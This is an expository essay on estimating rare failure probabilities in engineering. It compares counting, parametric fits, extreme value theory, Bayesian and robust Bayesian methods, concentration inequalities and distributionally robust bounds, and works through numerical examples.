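*Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities under Varying Distributional Assumptions* (Ahn, Juneja and colleagues, Winter Simulation Conference, 2025) compares how much data different methods need to estimate a tail probability within 10% of its true value, p, with 95% confidence. The simplest method, like plain Monte Carlo, counts how often the quantity exceeds the limit. By the paper's estimate, it needs roughly 480/p observations. The other figures below come from applying the paper's formulas, which give sample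 sizes that are sufficient but may be larger than necessary.

| Method | Observations for a probability of 10⁻⁶ |
| --- | --- |
| Counting | About 480 million |
| Fitting an exponential distribution | About 150,000 |
| Fitting a Pareto distribution with a known minimum | About 150,000 |
| Fitting a normal distribution with a known variance | About 18,000 |

The exponential and Pareto figures are the same because dividing a Pareto variable by its minimum and taking the logarithm gives an exponential variable. A heavy tail is therefore no harder to estimate than a light one if the engineer knows its exact form.

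All the savings depend on choosing the right family of distributions. Ahn and colleagues give the example of a data set with a mean of 10 and a variance of 2. A normal fit gives a probability of about 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ of exceeding 16.3, while a generalised Pareto fit to the same data gives a probability about 1,000 times higher.

Extreme value theory is meant to remove that choice, but it did badly in their tests. Even when the data followed a generalised Pareto distribution exactly, their fitting method needed more observations than counting did for probabilities down to about 10⁻⁶. Researchers commonly apply the theory to probabilities between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻², where counting may be more reliable. Another experiment used data with a heavy tail that only approximately followed the generalised Pareto form. After more than a billion observations, the fitted estimate of a probability near 10⁻⁶ was still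 more than 10% off at every cut-off they tried. Counting would typically have been off by about 3%.

The first of these results probably depends on how they fitted the curve. They estimated ξ with a version of the Hill estimator, which suits pure power laws and converges slowly for a generalised Pareto distribution. For the distribution they simulated, standard large-sample theory implies that maximum likelihood would need only about 430,000 observations. They also set ξ to 0.5 in their simulations, just outside the range their theorem covers. The experiment with the approximate tail is more worrying, because a better estimator can't remove an error in the form of the curve. However, they describe its outcome without giving the figures.

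Ahn and colleagues also point out that 95% confidence is a strange standard for such small probabilities. A cautious assessor who assumed certain failure whenever the estimate was wrong would have to report a failure probability of at least 5%, however small the estimate. The number of observations needed grows only logarithmically as the permitted chance of error shrinks. Reducing that chance from 5% to one in a million takes about four times as many observations.

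Counting is practical when data are plentiful, as in network traffic or computer simulation. Strength tests often destroy the part, so an engineer may have only a hundred results. A count will almost certainly find no failures, and a cut-off high enough to isolate the tail will leave almost no results to fit. Freudenthal thought only physical reasoning could justify extrapolating so far. For strength tests, that means knowing what flaws the manufacturing process can produce and how often inspectors miss them.

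## Whether ignorance can be expressed as a distribution

An engineer with only a hundred strength tests can't tell what the tail of the strength distribution looks like. Bayesian statisticians still seek a single failure probability, by treating the distribution itself as uncertain. The engineer assigns probabilities to the possible distributions (the prior), revises them as data arrive (the posterior), and averages the failure probabilities the distributions imply, weighted by the posterior.

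Take the earlier input that looks normal but may be a mixture with a wider curve. Its failure probability is 10⁻⁶ without the wider curve and 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ with it. An engineer who gives the second possibility a 10% chance calculates

0.9 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.1 × 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ = 6.7 × 10⁻⁶

which meets a threshold of 10⁻⁵. If the engineer's 10% were above about 16%, the system would fail to meet it. A lot therefore depends on whether the engineer must have such a number, and on where it comes from.

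### One probability for every event

The claim that a rational engineer must have one rests on four premises:

1. A rational agent can compare any two options, including bets on anything uncertain.
2. These comparisons reveal a number for each event. Someone whose fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains is $10 treats rain as 10% probable.
3. The numbers must obey the rules of probability, or the agent's choices are inconsistent.
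4. An unknown input distribution is uncertain in the same sense as the weather, so it needs probabilities too.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defended the third premise in the 1930s with an argument about betting. Suppose an engineer is willing to buy or sell two tickets. One pays $100 if a system fails, and the engineer prices it at $5. The other pays $100 if the system doesn't fail, and the engineer prices it at $97. Someone can sell the engineer both for $102, and the engineer then collects $100 whatever happens, for a loss of $2. If the prices added up to less than $100, someone could buy both tickets from the engineer, who would again be certain to lose money. Only prices that add up to $100 avoid a certain loss, and similar bets guarantee a loss to anyone whose prices break the other rules of probability.

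Leonard Savage, an American statistician, replaced the bets with preferences in 1954. In his theory, an agent must be able to rank any two acts, and if two acts have the same result unless some event happens, that shared result must not affect their ranking. From these axioms and a few others, he proved that the agent acts as if maximising expected utility with exactly one probability for each event.

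Some Bayesians also cite a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox, which they read as proving that any natural extension of logic to uncertainty must be Bayesian. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, point out that the original theorem was incomplete. The repaired versions need further assumptions that people dispute, including that a single real number can always represent what someone knows about an event.

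The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley rejected the first premise. In Walley's theory, an agent has a highest price for buying a ticket and a lowest price for selling it, and may decline to trade at prices in between. Suppose the engineer thinks the chance of a wider curve is between 5% and 30%. The failure probability is then between 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. For a ticket that pays $1 million if the system fails, the engineer will pay up to $3.90 and will sell for $18 or more. No combination of such trades guarantees the engineer a loss, because the engineer expects at least to break even on each trade under every probability in that range.

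De Finetti's argument therefore excludes sets of probabilities only if the agent must buy and sell at the same price. A Bayesian can rightly answer that engineers have to approve or reject a design and can't decline to trade, but a forced choice needn't reveal a belief. An engineer who rejects the design may think failure probable, or may have no settled view and prefer caution. The coherence arguments seem to show that acting on a single probability is consistent, not that it is required. Someone with a set of probabilities still needs a rule for choosing when those probabilities favor different choices.

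Even an engineer who accepts all four premises can't derive a probability from them. Assigning 1% to the wider curve is as coherent as assigning 30%, but the system passes at 1% and fails at 30%.

### Indifference

The oldest rule for choosing a probability is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any of them. It works well for dice, but for a continuous quantity the resulting probability depends on which variable the engineer treats as evenly spread.

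Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 cm, and nothing else is known about them. Someone could spread the probability evenly over side length, face area or volume.

| Evenly spread variable | Side under 0.5 cm | Side under 0.001 cm | Side over 0.999 cm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Side | 50% | 10⁻³ | 0.1% |
| Area of a face | 25% | 10⁻⁶ | 0.2% |
| Volume | 12.5% | 10⁻⁹ | 0.3% |

The failure probability varies with the choice of variable by a factor of a million if cubes with sides under 0.001 cm cause failure, but only by a factor of three if the largest cubes do. The choice matters most where changing the variable stretches or squeezes the scale most, which is often in the tail for a quantity that can be close to zero.

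For the gun, the choice matters little because the range of speeds is narrow and failures are fairly common. Spreading probability evenly over the ball's kinetic energy instead of its speed would lower the failure probability from 3.8% to about 3.4%. But engineers describe many quantities in two equally natural ways, such as the stiffness of a spring and its inverse, or a failure rate and the average time between failures. In those cases, indifference gives no reason to prefer one answer to the other.

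### Maximum entropy

The physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed a more general rule in 1957. The engineer chooses the density f with the greatest entropy, −∫ f ln f, among those that match the known averages. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, so Jaynes thought this choice added the fewest assumptions to the known facts. If only a range is known, the rule gives the uniform distribution, which brings back the problem with the cubes. It gives the exponential distribution for a positive quantity with a known mean, and the normal distribution for a quantity that can take any real value and has a known mean and variance.

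The normal result follows from a standard calculation. At the maximum, the logarithm of the density must be a constant plus a multiple of each function whose average is fixed:

ln f(x) = c + λ₁x + λ₂x²

The density therefore falls off like e^(−x²/2) in standard units, so its tails are very light. Values far from the mean use up the permitted variance quickly. Putting 1% of the probability six standard deviations from the mean takes up 36% of the variance. The other values then have to crowd together, which lowers the entropy by more than the rare values raise it.

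Under the maximum entropy rule, the tail depends on which averages the engineer happened to record. If the engineer recorded the average of ln(1 + x²) instead of the mean and variance, the rule gives a tail that falls only as a power of x. Maximizing entropy limits what is assumed about the distribution as a whole, but most of the entropy comes from typical values, so the rule does not protect against rare failures.

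The ratio of Chebyshev's bound to the normal tail probability grows quickly with distance from the mean. At six standard deviations, Owhadi and colleagues put it at 14 million, though they call the comparison "almost perversely extreme" because even a moderate sample would expose the distribution that attains the bound. The ratio is still about six million if the distribution must have a single peak.

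More data may not correct an estimate of the tail. Owhadi and colleagues consider a Bayesian who assumes that the data are normal and puts a prior on the mean and standard deviation. As data accumulate, the estimates of both approach their true values, and every estimated tail probability approaches the value for that normal curve, whatever the real tail is. The prior gives the mixture zero probability, and no amount of data can change that. Even with unlimited data from the mixture, this engineer would estimate a failure probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, when the true one is 5.8 × 10⁻⁵.

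Some researchers use a convenient distribution and trust only the qualitative conclusions. Ben-Haim quotes the engineers Murota and Ikeda, who did this for the buckling of imperfect trusses and expected those conclusions to hold for many other distributions. He replies that reliable design also needs quantitative results.

### When the uniform distribution is the worst case

Control engineers have found a different reason to use the uniform distribution. Barmish and Lagoa (1997), in *The uniform distribution*, assume that the uncertain inputs are independent and that each lies in a known interval centred on its nominal value. Each input's density must be symmetric about that value and never increase with distance from it. Among all such distributions, the uniform distribution over the full intervals minimizes the probability that the system's frequency response stays within a target set that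 is convex and symmetric about the nominal response.

*Distributionally Robust Monte Carlo Simulation* (Lagoa and Barmish, 2002) states the result for any system whose acceptable inputs form a convex set symmetric about the nominal point. The one-input case shows why. Every density in the class is a blend of uniform densities on intervals from −t to t, where t is at most the permitted limit r. If the system works when the input is within c of its nominal value, the probability of success under one of these uniform densities is c/t, or 1 if t is below c. This probability is smallest when t equals r.

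The result can be less pessimistic than worst-case analysis. In one example, a calculation has 15 uncertain entries, and worst-case analysis guarantees acceptable accuracy only if no entry is off by more than about 0.0112. If the errors can reach 0.018, the largest failure probability in the class is only about 10⁻⁴.

If the acceptable inputs don't form a convex symmetric set, the uniform distribution over the full ranges may not be the worst. Lagoa and Barmish prove that the worst case can still be a set of uniform distributions, but possibly on narrower intervals around the nominal values. In their example, a circuit with two uncertain capacitors fails if its output exceeds 96.3 volts. The chance of failure is 31% when both capacitances are uniformly distributed over their full ranges, which extend about 0.47 and 1.9 microfarads either side of their nominal values. The worst distribution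 in the class keeps them within 0.17 and 0.275 microfarads of those values and raises the chance of failure to 51%. More precise manufacturing would make this circuit less reliable, because many of the failures occur near the nominal values.

This reasoning can turn the gun's 3.8% into an upper bound. Suppose the gunner learns that thickness, angle and speed are independent, and that each has a symmetric distribution whose density never increases away from the middle of its range. The failures lie in one far corner of the combined range, and the failure rate rises increasingly steeply towards it. Widening any of the distributions therefore adds more failures on one side than it removes on the other, so the uniform distribution over the full range gives the highest failure rate of any that meet these conditions.

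Indifference would also give 3.8%, but on the grounds that the gunner knows nothing about the distributions. Barmish and Lagoa instead assume that the distributions have certain properties, such as symmetry, which an engineer can check and may find false. If a supplier sends mostly thick plates, the distribution isn't symmetric and the bound no longer applies. The assumptions also refer to a particular variable. If the sides of the cubes have a symmetric distribution, their volumes generally don't, so an engineer has to establish which variable is symmetric rather than pick one for convenience.

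In *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*, Bai, Tempo and Fu justify the uniform distribution by two other criteria and drop the requirement of a convex symmetric set. The first criterion allows any distribution that has a density on the box of permitted inputs. An assessor picks one, and an opponent then places a failing region of fixed volume where that distribution gives it the highest probability. The uniform distribution minimizes this highest probability because it gives every region of the same volume the same probability.

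However, Bai and colleagues point out that the theorem favours whatever distribution the assessor uses to define volume. Measuring cubes by their sides gives a different answer from measuring them by their volumes, so this criterion has the same weakness as indifference.

Their second criterion concerns the search for a worst case. It compares sampling densities by how many random samples they need to come within ε of the response's largest value, with a chosen confidence. The response can be any function whose slope is at most L. The densities compared with the uniform one also have slope at most L, and each falls below it somewhere. Bai and colleagues conclude that uniform sampling needs the fewest samples, because the response's peak could lie where another density is low. However, their proof overlooks the edges of the box, and with one input, a density that rises towards both ends can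 need fewer samples. The argument is a reason to search evenly, but it has no bearing on how often the dangerous inputs occur in use.

### Ranges of priors

Robust Bayesian analysis applies Bayesian updating to a class of plausible priors instead of a single one. The engineer computes the posterior for every prior in the class, sometimes under several models of the data, and reports the range of posteriors. If the range is narrow, the choice of prior hardly matters.

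In the example with the wider curve, a belief between 5% and 30% gave failure probabilities on both sides of the 10⁻⁵ threshold. Suppose the engineer takes 1,000 measurements and finds none more than 5 away from the mean. This is weak evidence because the mixture would usually produce the same result, so the range of beliefs only moves to between 4.6% and 28%. The failure probabilities still fall on both sides of the threshold.

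Some inferences are much more stable. Owhadi and colleagues describe a bag with 101 fair coins and one that always lands on heads. If someone draws a coin at random and gets ten heads in ten flips, the chance that it is the always-heads coin is 91%. If the other coins actually land on heads 49% of the time, the correct figure is 93%, and miscounting the coins by two barely changes the estimate. They note that Bayesian methods are robust when there are finitely many possible outcomes, or when the class of priors has only a few unknown parameters.

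### Bayesian brittleness

With continuous data, the conclusions can be extremely unstable. Owhadi and colleagues start from a Bayesian model in which each value of a parameter θ specifies a distribution for the data. They keep the prior on θ but allow each of these distributions to be replaced by another within a small distance α, measured by either total variation or the Prokhorov metric. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The Prokhorov metric also counts distributions as close if slightly shifting the values turns one into the other.

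A theorem about Bayesian inference shows that, however close other models are required to be to the original model, their posterior estimates of a quantity range at least as widely as the quantity itself did under the original prior. If that prior allowed failure probabilities from 0 to 1, some nearby model gives a posterior estimate close to 0 and another gives one close to 1. Collecting more data does not narrow this range. The theorem applies when the data are sufficiently precise and the model makes any exact reading very improbable.

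In their simplest example, the aim is to estimate the mean of a quantity between 0 and 1 from one measurement. The parameter θ also runs from 0 to 1, with a uniform prior, and the data cluster near 1 when θ is close to 1. The measurement is 0.5, so by symmetry the original model gives a posterior mean of 0.5.

The second model is the same except in a narrow interval around 0.5, where it divides the density by a billion for every θ below 0.999. Narrowing the interval can bring the two models arbitrarily close in total variation. But under the second model, a reading of 0.5 is almost impossible unless θ is at least 0.999, so observing one raises the probability of those values from 0.1% to about 99.9%. The posterior mean is then close to 1, and a similar change to the model could bring it close to 0.

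Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*, prove a related result for an engineer who specifies only part of the prior, namely a probability distribution for the first k moments of an unknown distribution on the range from 0 to 1. For any k and any number of readings, the possible posterior means come to fill the whole range as the readings become more precise. Wasserman (2013), in *Wasserman on Wasserman*, counted the brittleness results among the challenges to Bayesian inference that he thought were still unanswered.

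### Are the perturbations realistic?

Critics reply that nobody would hold a model with a gap exactly where the measurement later falls. If the gap is 0.001 wide and the engineer fixes the model before taking the reading, the reading will land in the gap less than one time in a thousand under the original model. Owhadi and colleagues answer that worst-case priors in a sensitivity analysis always depend on the data, so the objection would rule out robust Bayesian analysis altogether. They concede that robustness can be measured in other ways, such as by how the posterior varies over data that haven't yet arrived. The critics seem right that a model chosen in advance will rarely have a gap where the reading falls. The theorem still shows that being close to the truth in total variation doesn't guarantee a good posterior.

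Another objection is that these models make the observed data absurdly improbable. To test this, Owhadi and colleagues limit how improbable the data can be. A system fails when a quantity between 0 and 1 reaches 0.75, and the engineer's prior expectation of its mean is 0.375. Before any data, the largest failure probability is 50%. They then require every candidate distribution to give the data a probability within a factor of A of a reference value. With very precise readings, the largest posterior failure probability is

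1 / (1 + 1/A²)

If A is 1, the data are equally probable under every candidate, so the engineer learns nothing and the bound stays at 50%. The bound rises to 80% when A is 2 and to 99% when A is 10. If the limit applies to each reading separately, the factors multiply. With a tolerance of 10% per reading, the bound is 87% after 10 readings and more than 99.9% after 50.

No single error in this example is implausible, but all 50 have to go in the same direction, with the safe distributions giving every reading a slightly lower probability and the dangerous ones a slightly higher one. The bound is pessimistic because it allows for this coincidence, and the worst earthquake requires a similar one.

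The required precision is another limit. For the result about moments, Owhadi and colleagues give a formula for a single reading, which guarantees that the largest posterior mean exceeds 0.9 if the reading is accurate to about one part in a million when k is 1, and to about 4 parts in 10¹¹ when k is 2. The range may become wide at coarser precision, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. *Well-posedness of Bayesian inverse problems in quasi-Banach spaces with stable priors* (2017) says brittleness arises when the resolution of the data becomes infinitely fine, and treats it as an open question whether deliberately coarsening the data restores robustness in general.

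The choice of distance matters too. In a review of a related paper, the statistician Michael Evans notes that brittleness depends on the class of priors and how one measures robustness. *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019) recovers stability by using a different distance between models. Total variation limits only the absolute error, as with small failure probabilities, and an exact reading is so improbable that its relative error can be enormous. But if two models agree to within 1% on the probability of the observed data for every θ, their posterior odds can differ by only about 2%.

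A small change to the prior can also help. Owhadi and colleagues show that moving a little prior probability near the true distribution can make a Bayesian converge on the truth instead of on a wrong answer. If the engineer who was certain of a normal curve instead gave the mixture a prior probability of 0.1%, it would take something like ten thousand measurements for the mixture to become the more probable model, and the estimated failure probability would then rise towards 5.8 × 10⁻⁵. After a hundred strength tests, the engineer would usually still report about 10⁻⁶ with either prior.

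## Whether weak-assumption bounds stay useful when failures are very rare

An engineer who doesn't want to choose a prior can compute the largest failure probability that the known facts allow. For the gun, this bound was ten times the estimate based on an even spread of inputs. At aviation's threshold of 10⁻⁹, the same kinds of fact can give a bound millions of times the estimate.

### Means and standard deviations

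Suppose an engineer knows the mean and standard deviation of a quantity, and the system fails if the quantity exceeds a limit above the mean. The table shows how many standard deviations above the mean the limit must be to guarantee that the failure probability is no higher than each listed value.

| Also known | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (Chebyshev's bound) | 32 | 1,000 | 31,600 |
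| The distribution has a single peak (Gauss's bound) | 21 | 667 | 21,100 |
| The distribution is normal | 3.1 | 4.8 | 6.0 |

Chebyshev's margin shrinks by a third at every threshold ε if the distribution is known to have a single peak. If the distribution is known to be normal, the margin shrinks by a factor of 10 at ε = 10⁻³ and more than 5,000 at ε = 10⁻⁹, because Chebyshev's margin grows like 1/√ε while the normal margin grows only like √ln(1/ε).

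In the load-and-strength example, strength minus load has a standard deviation of 1.25. If this difference is normally distributed, raising the mean strength from 10 to 11.5 lowers the failure probability to 10⁻⁹. To guarantee the same probability by Chebyshev's inequality, without assuming normality, the mean strength would have to be about 39,500.

In the worst case behind the figure of 31,600, a quantity equals its mean in all but one use in a billion, when it is 31,600 standard deviations away. A million measurements of it would almost certainly be identical, and the engineer would estimate a standard deviation of zero. So at this threshold the engineer can't get the standard deviation that the inequality needs from a sample. An engineer who uses the sample value anyway is already making an assumption about the tail, namely that nothing enormous happens in the uses the sample missed.

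Higher moments have the same problem. If the engineer knows that the fourth moment is no larger than a normal distribution's, the margin falls from 31,600 standard deviations to 234. But a value 234 standard deviations out that occurs once in a billion uses would account for all of that fourth moment, and an ordinary sample would not include it either.

### Sums of many independent parts

Independence can help far more, provided that there are enough inputs. Take a total of n independent parts, each with a range of width 1 centred on its mean. Worst-case analysis requires a margin of n/2, the furthest the total can stray. Setting Hoeffding's bound equal to 10⁻⁹ gives

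exp(−2r²/n) = 10⁻⁹, so r = 3.22√n

| Number of parts | Hoeffding's margin | Worst-case margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10.2 | 5 |
| 100 | 32 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 322 | 5,000 |

With 10 parts, Hoeffding's inequality is useless because it requires a margin twice the largest deviation that can occur. The Hoeffding and worst-case margins are equal at about 41 parts. With 10,000 parts, assuming independence makes the margin 94% smaller than the worst-case margin.

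A better inequality would change these figures only slightly. Ten parts can all be at their upper limits as often as once in 1,024 uses, so no valid bound can give a margin below 5. With 30 parts, the probability of this is at most 2⁻³⁰, just under 10⁻⁹, so an optimal bound would start to improve on the worst case at 30 parts instead of 41. For large n, Hoeffding's margin is nearly the best possible. If every part is equally likely to be at either end of its range, the total is roughly normal with a standard deviation of √n/2, and six standard deviations equal 3.0√n.

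Wallstrom (2013), in *On the application of McDiarmid’s inequality to complex systems*, extends the comparison to any response function of independent inputs. If input i can move the response by at most Dᵢ, the effective number of inputs is

n_eff = (ΣDᵢ)² / ΣDᵢ²

This equals n when all the Dᵢ are the same and is smaller when a few inputs dominate. If the mean is midway between the response's extremes, McDiarmid's inequality can improve on the plain range only if

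n_eff > 2 ln(1/ε)

At a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, the right-hand side is 41.4, though the requirement can fall to as little as a quarter of this when the mean is off-centre and only one direction matters. A system with many inputs can still fall short. If 999 inputs have a range of 1 and one has a range of 200, the effective number is 35, which is below 41.4.

The gun's three inputs amount to only 2.8 equal ones. Passing McDiarmid's test would take at least 3.4, even at a threshold of 10% with a mean hole of 5.5 mm², so the gun could not pass however well it performed.

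Meeting Wallstrom's condition also doesn't guarantee a useful margin. To certify a margin of a tenth of the full range at a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, an engineer needs more than 1,000 equal inputs. Interactions between inputs loosen the bound further. If the response is the product of n inputs that each lie between 0 and 1, any one of them can move it by 1, so McDiarmid's margin is again 3.22√n. With 10,000 inputs, the margin is 322, even though the response can't vary by more than 1.

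### A critical test

*Rigorous Verification, Validation, Uncertainty Quantification and Certification through Concentration-of-Measure Inequalities* (Lucas, Owhadi and Ortiz, 2008) proposed using inequalities of this type to certify engineering systems. Hemez and Stull, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, tried McDiarmid's inequality on two problems in *Optimal Inequalities to Bound a Performance Probability* (2013). The first was a polynomial with two inputs, for which they could estimate the true probabilities by sampling. They found the bounds "too broad to be useful".

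The second was a real structure with uncertain material properties and an uncertain preload in a connection between a beam and a column. Hemez and Stull bounded probabilities for its resonant frequencies, using a detailed computer model already validated against vibration measurements, and reached the same verdict. They add that the bounds can be even worse if the engineer estimates them from too few runs of the model, and conclude that the theory may not suit engineering applications.

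Wallstrom's paper grew out of an attempt to understand these results, and his condition explains the first of them. Two inputs have an effective number of at most 2. With a centred mean, McDiarmid's inequality can then improve on the range only for failure probabilities above 37%, so it had little chance of doing well on a two-input polynomial. Wallstrom expects the same problem in many complex systems, because a few inputs often account for most of the uncertainty. In the computational examples he had considered, the effective number was often three or four.

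The loose inequality is only part of the problem. Owhadi and colleagues give the optimal bound for two inputs, which never requires more than the worst-case margin. If each input can move the response by 1, worst-case analysis requires a margin of 2. At a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, McDiarmid's inequality requires 4.55 and the optimal bound requires 1.99994, only 0.003% less than the worst-case margin.

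Wallstrom concludes that when there are few effective inputs, an engineer should simply use the range. He notes that the US nuclear weapons programme did this in the original version of its certification method, Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties, which compares the margin with half the range. If the margin is larger, the failure probability is zero, but many systems can't be built with such a margin.

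### Distributions close to a nominal model

Engineers often have a nominal model, such as a fitted normal curve, that they trust only roughly. They can define the admissible set as all distributions within some distance of this model. The worst-case bound at a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ then depends heavily on how they measure distance.

A common choice is relative entropy, the average of ln(f/f₀) under f, where f₀ is the nominal density and f the alternative. If the nominal failure probability is p and the relative entropy is at most κ, the worst distribution multiplies the density of every failing input by the same factor and slightly lowers the density elsewhere. The largest failure probability q satisfies

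q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] = κ

With κ = 0.01, a nominal failure probability p of 10⁻⁹ can become about 8 × 10⁻⁴. The nominal value has little effect on this bound because p appears only inside a logarithm. A nominal value of 10⁻⁶ gives 1.6 × 10⁻³, and 10⁻¹² gives 5 × 10⁻⁴, so making the nominal failure a million times rarer lowers the bound by a factor of only about three.

A relative entropy of 0.01 is a modest error, about the average when an engineer fits a normal curve's mean and standard deviation to 100 measurements. Shifting the curve by 0.14 standard deviations produces the same relative entropy but raises the failure probability from 10⁻⁹ to only 2.4 × 10⁻⁹. The bound is much higher because the set also contains distributions that use all the allowed relative entropy, κ, to make failing inputs more likely. The bound for a nominal failure probability of 10⁻⁹ stays below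 10⁻⁸ only if κ is below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸. Reducing the average fitting error to that level would take about 70 million measurements.

Other measures give very different results for the same nominal 10⁻⁹.

| Quantity limited to 0.01 | Largest failure probability |
| --- | --- |
| Error in the probability of any event (total variation) | 10⁻² |
| Relative entropy | 8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Mean square relative error of the density (chi-squared distance) | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
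| Relative error of the density at every point | 1.01 × 10⁻⁹ |

The four limits are not equally strict, so the table doesn't show that one measure is better. But only the last limit, which restricts relative errors in the tail, preserves the small nominal probability.

### Moving probability into the failing region

The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability must move, on average, to turn one distribution into another. Suppose the radius of the set is ρ. Moving a probability m over a distance d costs m × d, so

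m = ρ/d

is enough to bring a fraction ρ/d of all uses from typical values into failure. If typical values are six standard deviations from the limit, keeping this fraction below 10⁻⁹ requires a radius of at most 6 × 10⁻⁹ standard deviations.

The engineer would need an enormous sample to justify that radius. For a normal quantity, the observed distribution of N measurements is on average about 1.3/√N standard deviations from the true one. With 1,000 measurements the distance is 0.04, which allows 0.7% of uses to fail. Reducing the distance to 6 × 10⁻⁹ takes about 5 × 10¹⁶ measurements. Counting failures would estimate a probability of 10⁻⁹ to within about 10% from 10¹¹ measurements, 500,000 times fewer. Several inputs require a far larger sample, because the distance shrinks more slowly as N grows. For five inputs, it falls like N^(−1/5), and the required sample is of the order of 10⁴¹.

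Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021), in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*, prove a related result for nominal distributions with heavy tails. Over a Wasserstein set, the worst-case probability of exceeding x behaves like ρ/xˢ for large x, where s is a power the analyst chooses when defining distance, so the nominal tail has no effect on how fast the bound falls. They find that the nominal tail matters more for sets based on relative entropy and similar measures. An engineer with good physical reasons for a particular tail would lose that information by choosing a Wasserstein set.

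Recent work has made these bounds much easier to compute. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation* (Ahn, Chen and Zheng, 2026) considers normally distributed inputs and a convex failing region. It uses a version of the distance based on average squared movement, with a radius δ. The worst distribution results from moving the safe inputs nearest to failure into the failing region until the average squared movement reaches δ². The bound therefore equals the nominal probability of an enlarged failing region, which includes every input within some distance u of failure.

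Their algorithm estimates both u and the probability from one set of random draws. It uses importance sampling to place the draws near the enlarged region, finds the u that exactly uses up the allowance, and adds up the weights of the draws inside the region. They prove that for a fixed, large number of draws, the relative error shrinks towards zero as failure becomes rarer. Few simulation methods have this guarantee.

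The algorithm takes δ as an input, however, and doesn't help the engineer choose it. With one input and a failure limit at six standard deviations, the nominal failure probability is 10⁻⁹, but a δ of 0.1 raises the bound to about 1.3 × 10⁻³. A δ of 0.1 is the distance between two normal curves whose means differ by a tenth of a standard deviation, and 100 measurements can't rule out an error of that size. Ahn, Chen and Zheng prove that as the limit moves out to r standard deviations, the bound eventually falls no faster than δ²/r². At δ = 0.1, the engineer would need a margin of about 3,200 standard deviations to reach 10⁻⁹.

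### Convex tails

Another approach keeps the data's account of common values and assumes only a general shape for the tail. Lam and Mottet (2015), in *Tail Analysis without Parametric Models*, assume that beyond some cut-off a the density is convex, so that it falls ever less steeply. The normal, lognormal, exponential and Pareto distributions all have tails like this. The engineer needs three numbers at the cut-off:

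- β, the probability of exceeding a;
- η, the density at a;
- ν, how steeply the density is falling there.

The worst convex tail for a single failure region is made of two straight lines. Only the position of the kink between them is unknown, so a computer can find the bound by searching over one number. In practice, the engineer uses confidence limits for β, η and ν estimated from data, which adds a second number to the search. If the tail is convex, the resulting bound holds with at least the same confidence.

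When failure means exceeding a distant limit, the answer has a simple form. A convex curve can't drop below its tangent at a, so a triangle of area η²/(2ν) must lie under the density close to the cut-off. The rest of the tail's probability can stretch out in a long, nearly flat strip that reaches as far as anyone likes. For any limit beyond a + η/ν, the largest failure probability is therefore

β − η²/(2ν)

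This formula doesn't include the failure limit. Suppose an engineer knows that a distribution matches the standard normal up to 2. Then β is 0.0228, η is 0.054 and ν is 0.108, and the bound is 0.9% whether the limit is 3, 6 or 1,000. With a cut-off of 4, the bound is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. In each case a little under half of the probability beyond the cut-off can lie beyond the limit, so certifying a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ requires knowing the distribution out to about 5.9 standard deviations.

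The method does better when the question concerns a bounded interval. In one example, Lam and Mottet consider the probability of a value between 4 and 5, given 200 observations with none in that range. For the standard normal known up to 2, the convex bound on this probability is 0.23%, while the true value is 0.003%. Under the weaker assumption that the density never rises in the tail, a formula in Mottet and Lam (2017), *On Optimization over Tail Distributions*, gives a bound of 0.76%. The formula spreads the whole tail probability evenly from the cut-off to the far end of the interval and takes the share that falls inside the interval.

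Lam and Mottet also tested the method on an exponential distribution that they treated as known only below a point that 70% of values exceed. Their bound on a measure of financial risk was above the value from each of several fitted tails, and the gap narrowed as the measure gave less weight to large values. But for the same distribution, the formula bounds the probability of exceeding any distant limit at 35%, even a limit that the true distribution exceeds once in a billion draws.

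They accept that the bound can be too pessimistic and recommend it mainly for small samples. In *A Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework for Extreme Event Estimation*, Bai, Lam and Zhang (2023) tighten it with averages estimated from the data above the cut-off. In their comparisons with extreme value theory, the bounds were correct more often but wider. The cut-off is still hard to choose, because a low one leaves more of the tail unconstrained and a high one leaves few observations for estimation.

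Assuming a convex tail also excludes some of the failures that engineers fear most. For example, the flawed parts that Harris and Soms suspected would add a small bump to the strength distribution far below its mean, so the tail would not be convex.

### Facts about separate parts of the range

*Optimal Uncertainty Quantification under General Moment Constraints on Input Subdomains* (Jin and Sun, 2025) covers the case where an engineer knows more about where the inputs lie. Each input's range is divided into equal parts. The engineer knows how often the input falls in each part, and perhaps also the average and the average square of its values there. The inputs must be independent.

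Their largest example resembles Sun and Liu's impact test on a magnesium plate, but has ten uncertain inputs that vary by up to 10% either way. They split each input's range into four parts, used the probability and average for each part, and raised the failure limit to make failure rarer.

| True failure probability | Lower bound | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.100 | 0.092 | 0.118 |
| 0.0099 | 0.0009 | 0.027 |
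| 0.00099 | 0.000004 | 0.0067 |

The same information that gives a good answer when the failure probability is 10% gives an upper bound nearly seven times too high when it is one in a thousand. The lower bound worsens even faster. With eight parts and the average squares as well, the interval for a true value of 0.0134 narrowed to 0.0131–0.0136.

That last interval is probably too narrow. Jin and Sun estimated the probabilities from 50,000 random draws, which for a probability this small gives a relative error of about 4%, more than the reported distance from either bound to the true value. They also replaced the full simulation with a neural network. The figures are good evidence that the extra facts help, but they aren't strict bounds.

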